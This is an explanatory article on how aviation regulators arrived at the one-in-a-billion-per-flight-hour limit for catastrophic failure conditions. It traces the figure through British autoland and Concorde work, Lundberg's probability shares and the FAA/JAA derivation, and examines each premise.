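# The origin of aviation's one-in-a-billion-per-flight-hour target for catastrophic failures

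## What the one-in-a-billion target says

Regulators who approve large airliners ask that each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour or less. This is a design target for each failure condition, not the measured chance that an airliner crashes in an hour of flight. Engineers use calculation and argument to show that a design meets it. The target applies to the aircraft's systems, such as flight controls, electrical power and hydraulics. It appears in guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same number. It originated in British work on automatic landing and on Concorde.

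### Type certification, the rule and the guidance

Before a new airliner model can enter service, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. Early on, the agency sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each regulation, naming the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance, and the FAA judges whether those methods are technically sound. Ground and flight tests come later, and the FAA issues the type certificate once it has verified that the design meets every requirement. Certifying a new type takes five to nine years, according to the FAA. The agency delegates some of the checking to authorised people inside the manufacturers.

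Regulators class airliners as transport category aeroplanes. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplanes* page, this category is mandatory for any multi-engine aeroplane with more than 19 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds (about 8.6 tonnes). Its design rules are in part 25 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, where section 25.1309 covers systems and equipment. Under that section, as published in *Airworthiness Standards* on the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". A hazardous failure condition must be extremely remote, and a major one must be remote.

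Section 25.1309 of the FAA's regulations does not state the 10^-9 figure. The only probability it gives in figures is 1/1000, a ceiling on certain latent failures, which go undetected when they occur. The current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024 and revised criteria from 1970. EASA's equivalent rules are called CS-25. A manufacturer that wants approval in both the United States and Europe has to satisfy both sets, so the FAA moved its 2024 text closer to the European one after companies complained about the differences.

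The number appears in an FAA advisory circular, which describes one way of complying that the agency will accept. The current circular on section 25.1309 is AC 25.1309-1B, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (30 August 2024). It lacks the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The same was true of the version it replaced, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), whose methods were "not mandatory". A manufacturer that ignored the number would still have to obey the rule and convince the agency by other means that a catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable.

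A manufacturer can correctly calculate a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour for a failure condition and still not get approval. The FAA calls its numerical values "guidelines for acceptable risk" and treats meeting them as some of the evidence for compliance, but not necessarily enough.

### A failure condition: losing all electrical power

The FAA uses "failure" for something that happens to a part, such as a generator stopping or a valve opening when it should stay shut. A failure condition is the resulting state of the aircraft and of the people in or near it. One failure, several failures together, or a design mistake can cause it. Engineers assess it along with the phase of flight, the weather and outside events such as a bird strike. Many combinations of failures can lead to the same failure condition, and the probability target applies to the condition regardless of which combination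 causes it.

Loss of all electrical power is a good example because its severity depends so heavily on the design. On a traditional airliner, cables and linkages connect the pilots' controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. A crew without electricity can keep control of the aircraft while it looks for the fault. The Boeing 777-9 has fly-by-wire controls, which work by electrical signals and need continuous power. In its proposed special conditions for the Boeing 777-9 (2024), the FAA warns that losing these electrical systems "may be catastrophic to the airplane". (Special conditions are extra rules that the agency writes for a particular model when its design has a feature that the general rules do not adequately cover.)

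The general rule in this case, section 25.1351(d), requires that the airplane can fly safely for at least five minutes after losing normal electrical power, in weather good enough to fly by sight. The rule is based on the assumption that the power failed because every engine stopped, and that the crew can restart one within five minutes. The FAA no longer considers it safe to assume good weather, because airliners now spend much of their time flying on instruments. Nor does it still assume that stopped engines are the cause, because service experience on models with similar electrical systems has shown that at least a temporary loss of all electrical power for other reasons "is not extremely improbable".

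Under section 25.1309, an event that may be catastrophic must be extremely improbable. Boeing could show that permanently losing the generators on the engines and on the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine, is extremely improbable. Otherwise, it must show that the 777-9 can keep flying and land safely on backup sources for the longest diversion for which it wants approval. Those sources may include batteries and a ram-air turbine, a small windmill in the airstream that drives a generator or pump. With working backups, losing the normal generators is no longer catastrophic. The catastrophic event is then losing the generators and backups together, which is far less likely. The Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* notice records that the FAA has since issued the amended conditions in final form.

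The agency applied the same reasoning to two business jets in its special conditions for the Gulfstream G700 and G800 (2024). The manufacturer's tests must allow for a loss of power at night, in instrument conditions, at the most critical phase of the flight and under the worst electrical load. A failure condition is assessed along with its circumstances because the same loss of generators would matter much less at noon in a clear sky.

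A related fault in the Boeing 787 came to light in a laboratory in 2015. Each of the aircraft's four main generator control units contained a software counter that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, they would enter that mode together, regardless of the phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all AC power. In its Federal Register directive (2015), the FAA warned that this could lead to loss of control. It ordered operators to power the aircraft down at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour's labour, or $85, each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the repeated shutdowns with new software.

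Having four units did not protect against this fault, because each had the same counter with the same limit. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A calculation that treated the units as independent and multiplied their four small failure probabilities would have produced a tiny number that did not account for the fault.

### The scale of severity and probability

In the 2024 circular, the FAA sorts failure conditions by their effects. Conditions that don't affect safety but may inconvenience passengers or cabin crew have no probability limit. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the pilots' work, for example by requiring a routine change of flight plan. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or makes the pilots' work significantly harder, and may injure people on board. A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins, overloads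 the pilots so much that they can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people other than the pilots. A catastrophic condition kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA also classifies any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless other guidance provides otherwise.

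The table lists the probability the FAA allows for each of the four classes that affect safety. For each limit, the last column shows how long one machine, running day and night, would take to accumulate the corresponding number of hours.

| Severity | Allowed probability | Meaning in words | Average probability per flight hour | One machine running without pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probable | Expected at least once in the life of each aircraft of the type | On the order of 10^-3 or less | 6 weeks |
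| Major | Remote | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but possible several times among a number of them | On the order of 10^-5 or less | 11 years |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but possible a few times across the whole fleet of the type | On the order of 10^-7 or less | 1,140 years |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet of the type | On the order of 10^-9 or less | 114,000 years |

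Each step up in severity tightens the limit by a factor of a hundred. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions, since it regards common industry practice as good enough. The 1988 circular had only three classes, minor, major and catastrophic, and placed the conditions now called hazardous at the upper end of the major class.

The limit therefore depends on how engineers classify a failure condition, which they do before calculating its probability. If they rate a catastrophic condition as hazardous, they apply a limit a hundred times looser, and a more precise calculation will not correct the mistake. The FAA acknowledged in 1988 that identifying and classifying failure conditions is "necessarily qualitative". The 2024 circular likewise calls for experienced engineering judgement at this stage, and for early coordination between the manufacturer and the authority.

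### "Extremely improbable" in words and in numbers

Section 25.4 gives the legal definition in words rather than as a number. It describes an extremely improbable failure condition as one "not anticipated to occur" during the combined working lives of all aircraft of one type. The FAA explains that it intended a broader meaning, a condition so unlikely that nobody expects it on any transport aircraft to which the standard applies. But the agency certifies one type at a time, so in practice each manufacturer has to show that the condition is not expected in its own fleet.

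The numerical definition is an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The FAA is willing to read "on the order of" as a factor of three, so a calculated 3 × 10^-9 could pass, and it may accept a larger factor case by case. The average is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the operating lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The risk on an individual flight may be higher or lower than this average.

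A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any aircraft will fly, so the figure makes better sense for a fleet. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airliners of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour would be expected to occur 0.09 times, which means a roughly 9 per cent chance of it ever happening on that type. Most people would accept that as "not anticipated to occur". If the fleet flew ten times as many hours, the same condition would more likely than not happen at least once, so whether the numerical definition matches the verbal one depends on how much a type flies.

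The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. It allows only narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. The probability calculation is mostly about combinations of failures. Even for those, the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient because its methods and data are uncertain.

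The limit also applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition that the manufacturer identifies. Loss of all electrical power, for example, has its own allowance of 10^-9 per hour. If an airliner had 50 such conditions, all independent and at the limit, their combined probability would be about 5 × 10^-8 per hour, or one in 20 million. The probability of a crash also depends on the many causes that the rule leaves out. Engineers derived the 10^-9 limit partly from an assumption about how many catastrophic conditions a typical airliner has.

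That derivation matters because 10^-8 or 10^-10 would have sounded just as strict to a layman, and somebody must have had grounds for choosing 10^-9. It is also hard to see how anyone could confirm such a number before an aircraft carries passengers. The FAA did not ask for a direct demonstration. In 1988 it told manufacturers that they need not run tests to verify failure conditions they assumed to be catastrophic. Whether aviation's target can serve as a model for AI depends on where the number came from, why nobody tested it, and what manufacturers had to show instead.

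## How numerical safety targets entered aviation

British engineers first applied probability to aircraft safety when they worked out how strong to make the structure. In May 1939 the structural engineer A. G. Pugsley and R. A. Fairthorne wrote *Note on Airworthiness Statistics* for a government research series. In *Structural Safety*, Pugsley (1955) recalled that the paper "received practically no attention" and did not appear in print until after the Second World War. A sequel in 1942 "brought smiles to the faces of practical designers".

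The sequel, *A Philosophy of Strength Factors* (Pugsley, 1944), related accident rates to strength factors, the margins by which designers make a structure stronger than the loads they expect it to meet. Severe gusts are rarer than mild ones, and aeroplanes built to the same design differ in strength. A structure breaks when an unusually high load meets an unusually weak example. A designer who knows how loads and strengths vary can estimate how often this will happen, and then choose a margin to suit a given accident rate. Practical designers accepted this reasoning after metal fatigue destroyed Comet jet airliners in 1954.

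The Standing Committee on Performance of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, delivered its final report in August 1953. The committee studied aircraft performance, such as how much runway an aircraft needs and how steeply it can climb after an engine fails. These vary from one take-off to the next with temperature, weight and the pilot's technique, so any minimum standard involves a decision about how often an aircraft may fall short of it. *Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994), a review of what aviation contributed to modern reliability engineering, cites both the 1939 note and the ICAO report.

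Strength and performance both concern the aircraft as a whole. For the equipment on board, regulators still largely described acceptable risk in words. In the early 1960s, safety standards very often required the risk of a serious event to be "extremely remote", without giving a number.

### Automatic landing and one in ten million

In the 1950s, radio beams could guide an airliner down to about 200 feet. The pilot then had to see the runway and land by hand, or abandon the approach. If the autopilot failed on the way down, the pilot took over. A system that lands in fog removes this protection, because a pilot who can't see the runway has little chance of finishing the landing if the equipment fails just above it. An electronic fault could cause a crash by itself, so somebody had to decide how rare such a fault should be.

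Britain faced this decision early because its engineers chose full automation, while American specialists preferred to give the pilot better aids. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, part of the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment, demonstrated an automatic landing system in 1950. By October 1958 it had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings, using a single channel of equipment with no backup. In 1959 British European Airways (BEA) and the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) placed contracts to develop the system for two new airliners, the Trident and the VC10.

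The airlines wanted to stop losing money to fog. *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969), a report of an address by the unit's head, O. B. St. John, describes the cost and confusion of cancelled and diverted flights. According to the report, passengers and cargo would make up about 6 per cent of the total weight of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner then under development, while the extra fuel it carried in case it had to divert was likely to exceed 10 per cent. An aircraft that could rely on landing at its destination could carry less of this fuel.

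According to Bond's *Aircraft System Safety* (2006), the companies developing automatic landing asked the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards at the time, to specify numerically how reliable the equipment had to be. In November 1961 the Board issued its Paper 367, *Airworthiness Requirements for Auto-flare and Automatic Landing*, which set a target of one in ten million.

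That target applied to each landing. *Autoland Development for the VC10*, by Lumsden, a former scientist at the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, gives the requirement as less than one fatal accident during the automatic manoeuvre in ten million landings. Bond expresses it per flying hour. Lumsden's measure is more convincing because he specifically mentions the landing manoeuvre, and the equipment matters most in the last moments of a flight. The difference affects how much risk the target allowed. If flights average two hours, one accident in ten million landings is 5 × 10^-8 per flight hour. If the critical part of the landing lasts one minute, the same risk is 6 × 10^-6 per hour spent in that part.

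The accident data behind the target are less certain. Bond writes that the Board had collected a great deal of information on the causes of landing accidents. He gives an overall rate of about one accident per million flying hours, with system failures accounting for about one per ten million, and says that the Board set its target for new systems below the rate for system failures. On this account, the Board wanted automatic landing to be safer than existing systems, which is consistent with St. John's description of the target as "a higher level than yet attained".

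But Bond was writing more than 40 years later, and he gave rates per flight hour, whereas the target was per landing. A Swedish estimate from 1962 was about three fatal accidents per million flying hours in scheduled aviation, three times Bond's overall rate. The two estimates may cover different countries or define an accident differently. The FAA gives Bond's two rates in its own history, but as assumptions made for Concorde. It is reasonable to accept that the Board consulted accident records, but these exact rates are not established as the basis of the 1961 target.

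To meet the target, a single autopilot would have had to fail dangerously less than once in ten million landings, which was far beyond what 1960s electronics could offer. If an aircraft has two autopilots that fail independently, and either can complete the landing, each can fail once in about 3,200 landings and both will fail on the same landing only about once in ten million. Elliott Brothers, which made the VC10's autopilot, therefore adopted a duplicated system in which monitors detected a fault and switched control to the second channel. Lumsden reports that this reduced the reliability required of each autopilot to a practical level. The engineers also isolated the two channels so that one fault would be less likely to disable both.

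In service the channels were less independent than the simple multiplication requires. When the first one disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step with it, so the aircraft lurched as control changed over, and this made the second channel disconnect too. Engineers modified the system many times, but it still disconnected unnecessarily too often for landing in the worst visibility. British Airways, BOAC's successor, gave up on automatic landing for the VC10 in 1973. The airline made little use of the system anyway, because many VC10 routes went to parts of Africa and Asia where fog was seldom a problem.

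The Trident, which flew to foggier European cities, had more success. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a notice in the journal *Aircraft Engineering*, records that on 3 June 1965 the Board approved the Trident's automatic flare, which raises the nose just before touchdown. A week later, 80 passengers arriving at Heathrow became the first in the world to land with an automatic flare on a scheduled flight.

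The Board was slow to turn its target into formal regulation. *Autolanding and Safety* (Mayes, 1968) reported that the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the country's main design code, did not cover blind landing. The requirements for it were still technical notes and working drafts. Mayes, who worked for Smiths, the maker of the Trident's system, attributed this to the Board's reluctance to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

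### Lundberg's argument about the number of accidents

While the Board had set a target for one manoeuvre, Bo Lundberg, director general of the Aeronautical Research Institute of Sweden, wanted one for all of civil aviation, which he would then divide among the causes of accidents. In his 1962 lecture *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*, he started from the fatality rate, which had stopped improving in about 1953 at roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles. He converted this to three fatal accidents per million flying hours. At that rate, one in 33 airliners would crash during a service life of 10,000 hours.

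Lundberg accepted that the risk to an individual passenger was small enough to forget about. But he argued that people judge flying by how often newspapers report a disaster, not by the rate per hour. If traffic grows and the rate stays the same, disasters become more frequent and public confidence falls, even though no single flight has become more dangerous. He had first made this argument in 1958.

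About 800 passengers a year were dying on scheduled airlines in ICAO's member states. Lundberg projected the growth in traffic and estimated that, if the fatality rate did not improve, scheduled flights worldwide would kill around 30,000 people a year at the beginning of the 21st century. Adding charter flights brought the total to about 60,000 a year by around 2010, with three or four major crashes every day. He presented his traffic curves as a possible development and admitted that nobody could forecast 50 years ahead with any certainty.

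Lundberg's arithmetic is sound if traffic grows and the accident rate doesn't fall. His premise that the public responds to the number of accidents and will avoid flying as a result is weaker. His evidence for it was mainly alarmed comments in aviation magazines and studies that found fear to be a major disadvantage of flying. Many people in the industry thought it had already struck the best balance between safety and cost, and that most passengers would rather accept the existing risk than pay higher fares. Lundberg replied that this overlooked everyone who had not yet flown, about 75 per cent of Americans and 97 per cent of the world. He did not show what his programme would cost, and his statement that safety improvements "will always pay" rested more on conviction than on evidence.

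His argument also implies that the permitted accident rate must fall as traffic grows, or the number of accidents will rise. Lundberg proposed a goal for 1980 of one fatal accident in two million flying hours, a sixfold improvement, followed by stricter goals at intervals of about 15 years. Howard later made the same point about large jets in *Breaking through the 10^6 barrier*. Their fatal accident rate had stayed nearly level for more than 15 years, and because the fleet was growing, the rate had to improve greatly for the number of accidents to fall.

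To reach his goals, Lundberg proposed a method he called the "Allotment of Probability Shares". Regulators habitually added one rule after another without knowing the total risk that resulted. He wanted them to set the total first and then divide it. One share would go to causes that nobody could foresee. This share should be larger for a radically new kind of aircraft, which leaves less for the foreseeable causes and so makes the limits on them stricter. Regulators would divide the rest among the foreseeable causes, then subdivide those shares down to individual risks.

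The method works best for what Lundberg called "statistically controllable" risks. Engineers can analyze these mathematically, for example with data from many laboratory tests, and limit them to a chosen size by adjusting a design or maintenance factor, such as the stress on a part or the time between inspections. The method is poorly suited to collisions between aircraft, because their probability is so hard to calculate. For such risks, the allotted share would serve as a benchmark, and regulators should tighten the rules if collisions, for example, exceeded their share. Lundberg also wanted to make more risks statistically controllable by replacing human actions with fail-safe devices, and automatic landing was his main example.

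Lundberg would give a larger share to risks that were difficult or expensive to reduce. He also suggested considering how excusable the public would find an accident. He thought people could understand an engine failure but would never forgive a wing breaking from fatigue in fairly good weather.

By 1962, Lundberg had already proposed a share of about 10^-9 per flying hour for fatal fatigue failures. By his traffic estimates, that would allow one such accident worldwide every 30 to 40 years, and he wondered whether the limit should be ten times stricter. Designers would then divide the share among the wing, the fuselage and the other structural assemblies. Lundberg applied the figure to a whole class of structural failures, whereas the modern guidance applies it separately to each failure condition of the aircraft's systems.

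### Concorde and the origin of 10^-9 for systems

Lundberg spent much of the same lecture arguing against supersonic airliners, partly because their many new features would bring risks nobody could foresee. Bond writes that Concorde's manufacturers, the British Aircraft Corporation and Aérospatiale, recognised early on that such an advanced aircraft needed far more detailed safety analysis than its predecessors. They borrowed methods from NASA for working out how parts could fail and with what effects. But NASA had not estimated how probable the failures were, so the Concorde team turned to the Air Registration Board for requirements.

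In 1969, two documents extended numerical analysis from one landing system to the systems of an entire aircraft. The Board's Paper 484, *Proposed Method for Assessment of Airworthiness of Systems*, dates from January. TSS (*transport supersonique*) Standard 1-1, which set out airworthiness objectives for Concorde, dates from July.

Manufacturers grew wary of the method while they were still developing it. The British Aircraft Corporation set up a group for reliability, safety and maintainability, which learned early on the danger of becoming "probability happy". Bond explains that the team at first concentrated so hard on the numbers that it almost neglected engineering judgement. Adjusting figures until a system met its target could hide more basic questions about how the systems worked together.

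Historians disagree about when the team or its regulators first applied 10^-9 to a single catastrophic failure condition. According to an appendix to the FAA's 2024 circular, the Concorde standard sorted hazards into four classes, from minor to catastrophic, and gave probability figures for the first three. For catastrophic failure conditions, it relied on the rule against catastrophic single failures and limited their combined probability to 10^-7 per flight hour, without giving a figure for each condition.

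To show that the total probability of catastrophic failure was low enough, engineers would have had to analyse every catastrophic condition and add up the results, which the FAA calls "onerous and somewhat impractical". The British authorities dealt with this problem during Concorde's certification by limiting each condition to an equal share of the permitted total, which came to 10^-9 per flight hour. According to the FAA, this figure appeared in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which otherwise reproduced the Concorde requirements.

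Bond dates the same step earlier and presents it as the designers' own objective. He writes that during the early design stages the team assumed a number of potentially catastrophic conditions and set a "design aim" of a probability below 10^-9 for each.

Neither account is a contemporary record. The FAA says that the Concorde standard had no figure for a single catastrophic condition, but then writes that the probability values in its 1988 guidance were the same as those in the British requirements "and Concorde standard". The second statement can't be true of the catastrophic figure if the first is right. Bond had help from a former official of the Civil Aviation Authority, the Board's successor, but he doesn't name a Concorde document that contains the number.

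The evidence favours the FAA's version of how 10^-9 became a written requirement. That version distinguishes between the two sets of requirements and explains why a regulator who already had a limit for the total would want another for each condition. The dates also fit, since the Board published a new issue of the British requirements for aeroplanes in November 1971, when Concorde was flying but not yet certified. Bond may still be right that the designers were aiming for 10^-9 before then, because a manufacturer can work to a figure before a regulator writes it down. In either case, the number for systems came from the Concorde programme, not from the 1961 paper on automatic landing.

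Lundberg's influence is harder to judge. Tait cites the safety part of his lecture, and the FAA's history uses his phrase "statistically controllable" for the hazards the numbers apply to. It also describes the Concorde approach as assigning rates to categories of accident causes, which closely resembles his method. The British engineers may have known his proposal, but 10^-9 is a round number that they could easily have reached independently.

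### From British requirements to American guidance

Other manufacturers soon took up similar methods. Bond names the Boeing 747, the Douglas DC-10 and the first Airbus, the A300, and says that Fokker in the Netherlands sought help with its jets. Regulators spread the approach through a series of documents, which the table lists along with the earlier British ones. The dates of the British and European documents are from Tait.

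| Date | Document | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Air Registration Board Paper 367 | Automatic flare and landing |
| January 1969 | Air Registration Board Paper 484 | Method for assessing aircraft systems |
| July 1969 | TSS Standard 1-1 | Concorde |
| November 1971 | British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, Section D, issue 10 | British civil aeroplanes |
| December 1976 | Joint Airworthiness Requirements, JAR-25, change 3 | Large aeroplanes in the participating European countries |
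| September 1982 | AC 25.1309-1 | US guidance on systems in transport aeroplanes |
| June 1988 | AC 25.1309-1A | First revision of that guidance |
| August 2024 | AC 25.1309-1B | Current US guidance |

JAR-25 was a joint European counterpart to the American rules for large aeroplanes. Officials from Britain, France, West Germany and the Netherlands took part in the study group that prepared it. As with the American rule, the figures for its section 25.1309 were in separate advisory material.

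The British authority also wanted to introduce a code of practice for manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic. Bond reports that the industry's representatives could not agree to it, officially because they needed flexibility in their methods of analysis. Unofficially, some felt that the regulators were trying to tell them how to do their jobs. Manufacturers therefore had common numerical targets but no common code for the calculations.

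The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, in its first circular on the subject, but replaced the four British classes of hazard with a classification of aircraft functions as non-essential, essential or critical. Critical functions corresponded to the British catastrophic class, and the probabilities were mostly the same. The FAA and the European authorities brought their guidance closer together in the 1980s, but only the Europeans kept a separate "hazardous" class until the FAA added one in 2024.

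The limit for a catastrophic failure condition stayed at 10^-9 through all these revisions. Lundberg had wanted regulators to set a goal for the accident rate and tighten it as traffic grew. The FAA has kept the Concorde values, and writes that they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

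## The derivation, premise by premise

The FAA's 1982 and 1988 circulars gave airliner manufacturers the 10^-9 figure without the reasoning behind it. According to MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an unsigned technical page, the guidance on calculating risk in each circular amounted to two ambiguous sentences with no rationale. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators issued common rules before EASA existed, did explain the number in AMJ 25.1309, their counterpart to the 1988 circular. The FAA gives the same figures in the history appended to its 2024 circular. The argument has five steps:

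1. Serious accidents happen about once per million flight hours (10^-6 per hour).
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems cause about 10 per cent of them.
3. New designs should be no worse than existing aircraft, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours (10^-7 per hour).
4. An airliner has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
5. Each condition gets an equal share of the 10^-7, which is 10^-9 per hour.

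As a formula:

limit for each condition = accident rate × systems' share ÷ number of conditions = 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The arithmetic is sound. A hundred probabilities of 10^-9 add up to 10^-7, which is an upper limit on the chance that at least one of the conditions occurs in a given hour, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the exact chance is lower by only about 5 × 10^-15. Any weakness must therefore be in the inputs. The accident rate and the systems' share are estimates from accident records, "no worse" is a policy choice, and the regulators assumed the count of 100 and the equal division for convenience.

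### Once per million flight hours

The JAA cited "historical evidence" for the accident rate without naming a period, region or dataset. It counted serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes. The FAA referred to "severe" accidents, and reported only that the British authority considered the rate to be of this order when it drew up the Concorde standard in the 1960s. Neither regulator explained how bad an accident had to be to count.

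Other estimates are higher. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness, puts the worldwide rate in the 1970s at roughly four accidents per million hours from all causes. Vincent does not limit this figure to fatal accidents, which may be why it is so high. In 1962, Lundberg estimated three fatal accidents per million hours. ICAO figures reproduced by Bond are equivalent to 1.7 fatal accidents per million hours in 1975, 1.3 in 1985, 0.8 in 1995 and 0.7 in 2002. The series needs some caution because it then jumps to 3.15 in 2003, although Bond writes elsewhere that the industry made progress in reducing accidents that year.

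If the earlier ICAO figures are right, the world's airlines did not reach one fatal accident per million hours until between 1985 and 1995, long after Concorde entered service. The British regulators may have looked at a safer group of airlines, left out some causes of accidents, or rounded down. Every figure in the derivation is a power of ten, so rounding probably explains at least part of the difference.

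An error of this size has a limited effect on the target. The limit for each condition is proportional to the accident rate, so the 1975 figure would have produced a limit of 1.7 × 10^-9 and Vincent's a limit of 4 × 10^-9. The FAA interprets "on the order of" as within a factor of three, so the first limit would still count as on the order of 10^-9 and the second would fall slightly outside that range. Using an accident rate that was too low also made the target stricter.

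The choice of unit also affects whether a system meets the target. Wilson (1992), in *The Contribution of the EH101 to Improving Public Transport Helicopter Safety Levels*, points out that accident rates per hour favour aircraft that make long flights, because they spend less of their time taking off and landing. MathPages illustrates the same effect on the target with two systems. One has a constant probability of 10^-9 per hour of causing a catastrophe. The other has a probability of 2 × 10^-8 per hour during the first 30 minutes of each flight and none afterwards. On flights averaging ten hours, both come to 10^-9 per flight hour and just meet the limit. On two-hour flights, the second system comes to 5 × 10^-9 and fails, because the aircraft takes off five times as often in the same number of hours.

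### One accident in ten

The FAA says the British authority "roughly estimated" that systems caused 10 per cent of accidents. Neither the FAA nor the JAA gives the number of accidents behind this percentage or the rule for deciding which ones to include. The rule makes a large difference because accidents often have several causes.

Wilson, who worked for the manufacturer Westland Helicopters, ran into this problem when he examined 251 accidents to helicopters weighing more than 4,550 kg. In many of them, an engine lost power and forced the pilot to land, and then another failure or a mistake by the pilot damaged or destroyed the helicopter. An analyst could blame the engine, the pilot or both. Wilson attributed about 47 per cent of the accidents to airworthiness causes, but acknowledged that the reports were often so sparse that he had to rely on his own judgement. His figure does not refute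 the 10 per cent, because his category is wider than "systems" in the airliner derivation and helicopters depend on rotors and gearboxes that aeroplanes do not have, but it does show how much the share can vary with the type of aircraft and the method of counting.

For airliners, Bond reports that 11 of the 34 fatal accidents in 2005 (about 32 per cent) had technical or maintenance causal factors. This category is also broader than the one behind the 10 per cent figure, because it includes maintenance errors and accidents in which a technical fault was only one factor. Using 32 per cent in the derivation would give a limit of about 3 × 10^-9 for each condition. The 10 per cent figure is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of accidents caused mainly by system failures, but it is not a precise measurement.

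Attributing a higher share of accidents to systems leads to a more lenient target. If investigators had found that systems caused half of all accidents, the same argument would have allowed new designs five times as many system accidents. This is odd, since a poor record would normally be a reason to demand more improvement, but it follows from holding new aircraft to the standard of existing ones.

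### No worse than existing aircraft

The JAA wrote that it "seems reasonable" to require that system failures be no more likely to cause serious accidents in new designs than in existing aircraft. The JAA did not explain why it did not ask for an improvement.

Their account of the background suggests one reason. Newer aircraft relied on systems for more safety-critical functions, which had made the systems more complex. If a designer adds functions that can cause a crash, each function has to become safer to keep the total risk the same, so requiring the whole aircraft to be "no worse" already meant requiring better systems.

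Using the existing level of risk as the baseline also gave the regulators a number they could defend. Passengers were already flying at that level, and regulators could estimate it from the accident record. A regulator who wanted new aircraft to be twice or ten times as safe would have had to justify that factor separately.

A stricter target can also lead to more deaths if the added expense keeps useful equipment out of aircraft. *AC 23.1309-1C* (1999), the FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, noted that terrain warnings and advanced weather displays could greatly reduce some types of accident but were too expensive for most small aircraft. Certification added to the price, so fewer owners installed the equipment. This argument is weaker for airliners, because an airline can spread the cost over many thousands of passengers.

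Vincent describes the airliner target as an improvement. He attributes 10 per cent of his four accidents per million hours to systems, which gives four system accidents per ten million hours, and writes that the regulators set the objective at fewer than one per ten million because they wanted to improve safety. The JAA's version is better evidence of what the regulators intended, because they wrote it themselves and Vincent was writing decades later. But Vincent may be more accurate about what the target required. If the real accident rate was above one per million hours, a limit based on one per million required an improvement, even if nobody intended it.

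The main objection to "no worse", made by Lundberg, is that if the accident rate stays the same while traffic grows, the number of accidents grows too. A standard set in proportion to the other risks would also become lax by comparison if those risks fell. In the original figures, ten million flight hours bring ten serious accidents, one from systems and nine from other causes. If better training and air traffic control cut the nine to 0.9, systems that still caused one accident in ten million hours would be responsible for more than half of the total.

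Regulators could repeat the derivation with newer data. Using the ICAO rate for 2002 and keeping the other inputs unchanged gives a limit of 7 × 10^-10, which is still "on the order of" 10^-9. The FAA instead keeps the Concorde values because it considers aircraft's safety record in service acceptable. This differs from the original justification, which relied on estimates from the 1960s.

### A hundred catastrophic failure conditions

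The JAA wrote that the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about 100 potential failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. EASA kept the word in its guidance, and the training company Sassofia (2024) repeats it when explaining the target. The FAA describes the 100 conditions as "theoretical". The British authority assumed that there were no more than 100, so its figure is an upper limit instead of an estimate.

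A limit on the total was impractical, so they needed some number to convert it into a limit for each condition. Under a limit on the total, a brake maker does not know how much of the 10^-7 the autopilot's maker has used. If the estimate for one system doubled late in the programme, the aircraft manufacturer might have to reopen the analysis of every other system to keep the total within the limit. With a fixed limit for each condition, engineers can finish work on one system without waiting for the rest.

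The figure of 100 is arbitrary but at least plausible. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) illustrates it with a hypothetical example of ten subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Koopman (2024) remembered the assumption as perhaps ten conditions and was not sure that anyone had written it down.

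The count also depends on how engineers describe the conditions. Vincent writes that few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft. His examples are an unrecoverable loss of control and, while flying on instruments, having all the cockpit displays fail or show misleading information. Engineers could treat loss of control as one condition, or divide it into a jammed elevator, a rudder stuck to one side, a complete loss of hydraulic pressure and so on, each with its own allowance of 10^-9. Dividing one condition into five gives the designer five times the allowance for the same aircraft. The arithmetic doesn't prevent this, but the manufacturer has to agree its list with the regulator, which limits the scope for abuse.

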